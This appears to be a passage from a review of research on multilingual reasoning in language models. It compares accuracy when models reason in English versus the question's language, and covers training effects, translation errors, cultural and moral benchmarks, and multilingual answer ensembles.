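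### Hidden reasoning

Gemini 2.5 Pro's equal scores also don't show that this proprietary model reasons equally well in Lao, because it works through a problem before it writes the answer that the user sees. If a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning in Lao, the model can reason in English and then write an explanation in Lao. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did much the same on AIME without any such request. Han and colleagues report no check on the language of Gemini 2.5 Pro's hidden reasoning. MGSM-Pro gives better evidence on this point, because the model it tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote no hidden reasoning.

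Anthropic's documentation shows that outsiders have little control over the language Claude reasons in. In 2025, *Extended thinking tips* advised developers that Claude's extended thinking, its version of a reasoning trace, "performs best in English", though the final output could be in any language Claude supports. The guide gave no figures for the difference. It also said that developers could not supply the start of the trace, which is the most reliable way to force the language. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, developers using the Claude 4 models received a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. A researcher could therefore ask one of these models to think in Japanese, but could not measure how much of the trace was in Japanese.

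## Why English usually wins, and when it does not

A model can score low in a language such as Telugu because it understands the language less well or because it reasons less well in it. A model that reasons badly in Telugu may just have had very little training in doing so, and it matters whether more training closes the gap.

### Misunderstanding the question

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, measured the effect of misunderstanding the question by giving models a correct English version of it. They left the original question in place but started the reasoning trace with "I understand the question as", followed by the English version. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, which reasons mostly in English whatever the language of the question.

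This fixed most of the mistakes in low-resource languages. On the easiest problems in PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics test with four difficulty levels, the model's accuracy rose from 29.3% to 88.0% in Swahili and from 69.9% to 87.7% in Telugu. On competition problems, its Swahili score rose from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the 53.9% it scored in English. The English versions of the questions came with the test, so they would also have corrected any errors in the Swahili versions.

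A model's reasoning trace sometimes shows that it has not understood the question. In a Swahili problem about oranges, Qwen3-4B wrote "This is confusing" and then ignored a condition about one bad orange. Kang and colleagues built a detector for misunderstood questions and added an English translation only to those it flagged, about 20% of the total. Average accuracy across ten languages rose from 81.1% to 88.0%, nearly as high as the 89.4% from translating every question.

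Misunderstanding therefore explains most of the gap for a model that already reasons in English. The experiment doesn't measure how well the model would reason in Swahili, because the model never had to do so.

### Reasoning in another language

Barua and colleagues measured both kinds of loss. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model not previously trained to follow instructions, on 20,000 English reasoning traces. It then scored 94.6% on MATH-500 in English. The table shows its scores in four other languages (in percent) and the two losses (in percentage points).

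| Question language | English reasoning | Native-language reasoning | Loss in understanding | Loss in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4 | 89.2 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Japanese | 93.2 | 77.6 | 1.4 | 15.6 |
| Telugu | 90.2 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 60.2 |
| Swahili | 71.4 | 21.2 | 23.2 | 50.2 |

Most of the loss is in reasoning, the reverse of the pattern in the 2022 results. But all the traces this model learned from were in English, so the table shows how well a skill learned in English carries over to Telugu. A model trained to reason in Telugu might perform very differently.

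The 60 points lost in Telugu also include failures that have little to do with logic. Barua and colleagues counted an answer as wrong unless at least 90% of the response was in the requested language, and only 69% of Distilled-R1-32B's Telugu responses to AIME problems met that threshold. The model's Telugu responses to these problems averaged about 31,100 tokens, just under the limit of 32,768, so many probably reached the limit before finishing. Some traces in low-resource languages got stuck repeating the same sentence.

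Among the Distilled-R1 models, the larger ones, when reasoning in English, scored nearly as well on AIME questions in most languages as on the English originals. Reasoning in the question's own language stayed far behind, even in the larger models. In all nine languages, the 32-billion-parameter model reasoning this way did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model did when both the question and the reasoning were in English.

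With short chains of thought, the language of the question matters more than the language of the reasoning. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (Ko, Son and Choi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models on 8,011 mathematics problems in Korean and English. When the problems were in Korean, switching the reasoning from Korean to English raised scores by only 1 point on average. Switching both the problems and the reasoning to English raised them by 11.

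Barua and colleagues think the length of the chain explains the difference, since a longer chain means the model has to keep reasoning in the other language for longer. They checked this on MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. When Distilled-R1-32B reasoned in English, its responses averaged 2,900 tokens on MMLU-ProX and 11,300 on AIME. On MMLU-ProX, it did better on Chinese and French questions when it reasoned in the language of the question than when it reasoned in English. This fits the explanation, but MMLU-ProX also differs from AIME in subject and format.

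The Korean results also fit this pattern when broken down by difficulty. For Qwen2.5-7B, switching to English reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on grade-school problems but raised it by 4.2 points on competition problems from the MATH dataset. On a set of hard problems from Korean exams and olympiads, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 16.7%.

Those exam problems were originally in Korean, so translating them into English did not restore their original wording. Qwen2.5-7B's score still rose from 16.7% to 21.1% when it was given the English translations.

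The size of the reasoning loss depends heavily on the model. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) forced models to reason in a chosen language on MATH-500 by supplying the opening words of their reasoning. On Spanish questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output scored 80.2% when reasoning in English and 46.8% in Spanish. Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 92.2% in English and 93.2% in Spanish, so nothing about Spanish itself makes it a bad language for mathematics. On Swahili questions, all four models tested did better when reasoning in English, by 12 to 43 points.

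### How much training can change

Barua and colleagues tested how practice in a language affects reasoning in it. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on 1,000 reasoning traces, either in English or translated into the language of the test. When the copies reasoned in the test language, their average accuracy on MATH-500 across nine languages was 33.4% after training on English traces and 78.3% after training on translated ones. Part of the gain probably came from copies staying in the requested language more reliably. In the same experiment with Olmo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the gain was a smaller 16.5 percentage points.

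This doesn't contradict the losses Qi and colleagues found after training on translated examples, because they used far fewer examples and started with a model that had already learned to reason.

When models reasoned in a low-resource language, training on a small set of reasoning traces in that language worked better than training on a much larger English set. On Telugu AIME problems, Qwen3-8B-Base reasoning in Telugu scored 3.3% after training on 20,000 English traces and 15.3% after training on 1,000 Telugu traces. In French, the larger English set did slightly better, at 31.0% against 29.0%. But the model trained on 20,000 English traces scored 34.0% on the Telugu problems when it reasoned in English, more than twice the best score with Telugu reasoning.

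Pretraining data also matters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Alibaba trained on over a trillion more tokens, mostly mathematics in English and Chinese. Barua and colleagues gave both models the same English reasoning traces and tested them on MATH-500. With English reasoning, the mathematics version averaged 1 point higher than Qwen2.5-7B, but with native-language reasoning it averaged 12.6%, compared with 32.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Even in Chinese, it scored 39.8%, compared with 76.2%. Some of the gap may come from the mathematics version switching out of the requested language, which it did more often than Qwen2.5-7B on AIME.

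Pretraining on more languages seems to help. Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on text in 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5-7B. When it reasoned in English, its average score in other languages was 96% of its English score, up from 89% for Qwen2.5-7B. When it reasoned in those languages instead, the figure was 66%, up from 36%. Qwen3 also had twice as much training text, so the number of languages may not be the only cause.

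Models trained on the same solutions in different languages don't always perform equally well. Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating the Language Shell*, took English solutions to grade-school math problems, checked the answers, and translated the solutions without changing the steps. They trained small models on one version or the other and tested them on PolyMath. On Korean problems of medium difficulty, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 35.2% after training on the English solutions and 25.6% after training on the Korean ones. The corresponding German scores were 32.0% and 32.4%. A Gemma model showed no clear difference in any language, but it solved so few of the harder problems that its results on them are weak evidence.

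Qwen did best on the Korean problems, scoring 40.8%, after training on English solutions that kept names and key terms in Korean. Qwen may have read more mathematics in English than in Korean before this training, or the translated solutions may have been less natural to learn from.

### Rewarding native-language reasoning

A model can also learn through reinforcement learning instead of copying finished traces. It tries each problem several times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters this way, on automatically generated puzzles and mathematics in 11 languages. Some runs gave correct answers an extra reward if the model had reasoned in English, and others did so if it had reasoned in the language of the question.

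In languages the models had trained on, reasoning in English scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. These gaps are much smaller than the accuracy losses Qi and colleagues found when they forced models without this kind of training to switch language.

The averages leave out many of the hardest cases. A model can't be rewarded for reasoning in a language it never uses, so Dobler and colleagues rewarded native-language reasoning only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces were already in that language. For SmolLM3-3B and the Qwen3 models that had already learned to reason, this left only Chinese, plus German and Russian for one of them. Large gaps remained even among the combinations of model and language they kept. In several languages, including Spanish and Swahili, the smallest Gemma model scored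 more than 10 points higher on easy mathematics when it reasoned in English.

In a few runs, the model kept reasoning in the question's language despite being rewarded for English. Its scores were then close to those of models rewarded for reasoning in the question's language, and lower than in runs where the model did switch to English. This suggests that reasoning in English caused the higher scores.

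Just getting a model to reason in a new language can take much more preparation. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CAT-Thinking, to reason entirely in Japanese. Jinnai started with Swallow, a version of Qwen3-8B further pretrained on Japanese text, and trained it briefly on translated reasoning traces. Jinnai then used reinforcement learning, first with partial rewards for reasoning in Japanese and using the right format, then with stricter rewards for correct answers.

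The Japanese pretraining was essential. When Jinnai skipped it, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps of reinforcement learning. With it, the model was reasoning in Japanese every time within a few hundred steps. The brief training on translated traces also mattered, because without it every attempt received the same reward in 58% of batches on average, and the model could learn nothing from those batches.

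CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese, kept up with English-reasoning models on most English benchmarks but trailed them on the Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath. Jinnai suspects that this is because most of CAT-Thinking's training problems were in English. Swallow, one of the models it was compared with, used some Japanese in 73% of its reasoning traces on Japanese GPQA, so the comparison is not purely between Japanese and English reasoning.

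### Errors introduced by translation

A model that reasons in English about a Swahili question usually has to translate at least part of it, and may make mistakes in doing so. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) estimated that translation errors caused 77% of QwQ-32B's wrong answers to MGSM questions in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On GPQA, the figures ranged from 33% to 44%.

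These percentages are shares of the errors, so if the model gets 10 questions out of 100 wrong, 77% is about eight questions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled which errors came from translation, and it could have wrongly included some that had another cause.

The figures also don't show that the model would have succeeded by reasoning in the original language. A model that mistranslates "half of that" in the robe problem may misread the phrase in Japanese too. Overall, Saji and colleagues found that English reasoning was more accurate, and for Qwen3-32B its lead was much larger on GPQA than on MGSM. The results from Kang and colleagues instead suggest keeping the reasoning in English and giving the model a better translation.

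### Cultural and moral questions

There is only weak evidence that native-language reasoning is especially useful for questions about local customs, even though an English translation can lose important details. Forcing the s1 models to reason in the question's language brought only small and inconsistent gains on cultural questions. Longer reasoning, which had helped in mathematics, didn't help on two tests of cultural common sense and lowered the score on one of them.

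Tam and colleagues are more positive in their summary, concluding that reasoning in the question's language benefits cultural tasks. They tested this on CulturalBench-Hard, which covers 30 countries and regions, by forcing models to reason in each country's most widely spoken language. The gains they report average 1.0 point in southern Europe and 2.9 points in Oceania. If Oceania here means mainly Australia and New Zealand, where most people speak English, it is unclear how the reasoning language changed.

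*Language Matters* also covers harmful requests, with similarly mixed results. In six of seven languages, the share of requests that got a harmful response, averaged over the models, differed by at most 1 percentage point between English and native-language reasoning. In Russian, the share was 11.5% with English reasoning and 16.1% with Russian reasoning.

Jinnai's Japanese model, CAT-Thinking, did worse than Swallow on all three cultural benchmarks. On true-or-false moral judgments about everyday situations in Japan, CAT-Thinking scored 86.7% and Swallow 88.3%. On Jubaku, a Japanese test of cultural bias, CAT-Thinking scored 85.8% and Swallow 97.9%. CAT-Thinking also did worse on moral questions that came from English speakers and were translated into Japanese. Its extra training was mostly in mathematics, coding and logic, which may have weakened its social judgment in general, so the result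 is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning in Japanese.

The best result for native-language reasoning comes from moral dilemmas. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether an action was acceptable from a particular character's point of view, with "ambiguous" as a possible answer. It adapted the dilemmas to each culture instead of just translating them. For example, Amazon could become the Korean company Naver. It scored answers with macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to each type of answer.

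Lee and colleagues found that forcing Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language lowered its average score by 2.17 points. They then had the model choose relevant ideas from a list of 37 in ethics and psychology, and trained it on its own reasoning that had led to the right answer. When forced to reason in the user's language, the trained model scored 2.02 points higher than the original model did without forcing. In Hindi, however, the original model still did best.

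This shows that a model can become both more accurate and easier for its users to follow. But the change of language may not have caused the gain in accuracy. The comparison had no model with the same training that reasoned in English, so the training or the list of moral ideas could account for the whole gain.

*MultiNRC* (2025) uses questions that native speakers wrote in French, Spanish and Chinese. Translating the mathematics questions into English raised the average accuracy of 14 models by about 10%, but translating the cultural questions made no large difference. The test changed only the language of the question, so it can't show which language is better for reasoning. It does suggest that the advantage of English in mathematics doesn't come only from questions having been written in English first. Kang and Kim had found that some models did worse on local facts when asked in English,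 so the effect on cultural questions may depend on the model and on whether the questions require recall or reasoning.

### Combining several languages

A model may solve one problem in French and another in Korean, even if English is best on average. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, translated GPQA and MGSM questions into as many as 17 languages and collected one answer to each version. They measured how often at least one answer was right. With 17 answers per GPQA question, the multilingual set beat repeated attempts in English by nearly 10 points.

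When Qwen2.5-72B answered each GPQA question four times, at least one answer was right for 70.0% of questions if it used four random languages and for 65.9% if it used only English. But each question has four options, so four independent random guesses would include the right one about 68% of the time. Using several languages may therefore help partly by making the wrong answers more varied.

A user also needs some way to pick the right answer. When Gao and colleagues took the most common of the four answers, Qwen2.5-72B scored 51.7% with randomly chosen languages and 53.6% with repeated English attempts. Asking the models to judge their own answers didn't produce the gain either. A few language combinations beat English in a majority vote, but the researchers had picked those combinations by their results on the same test.
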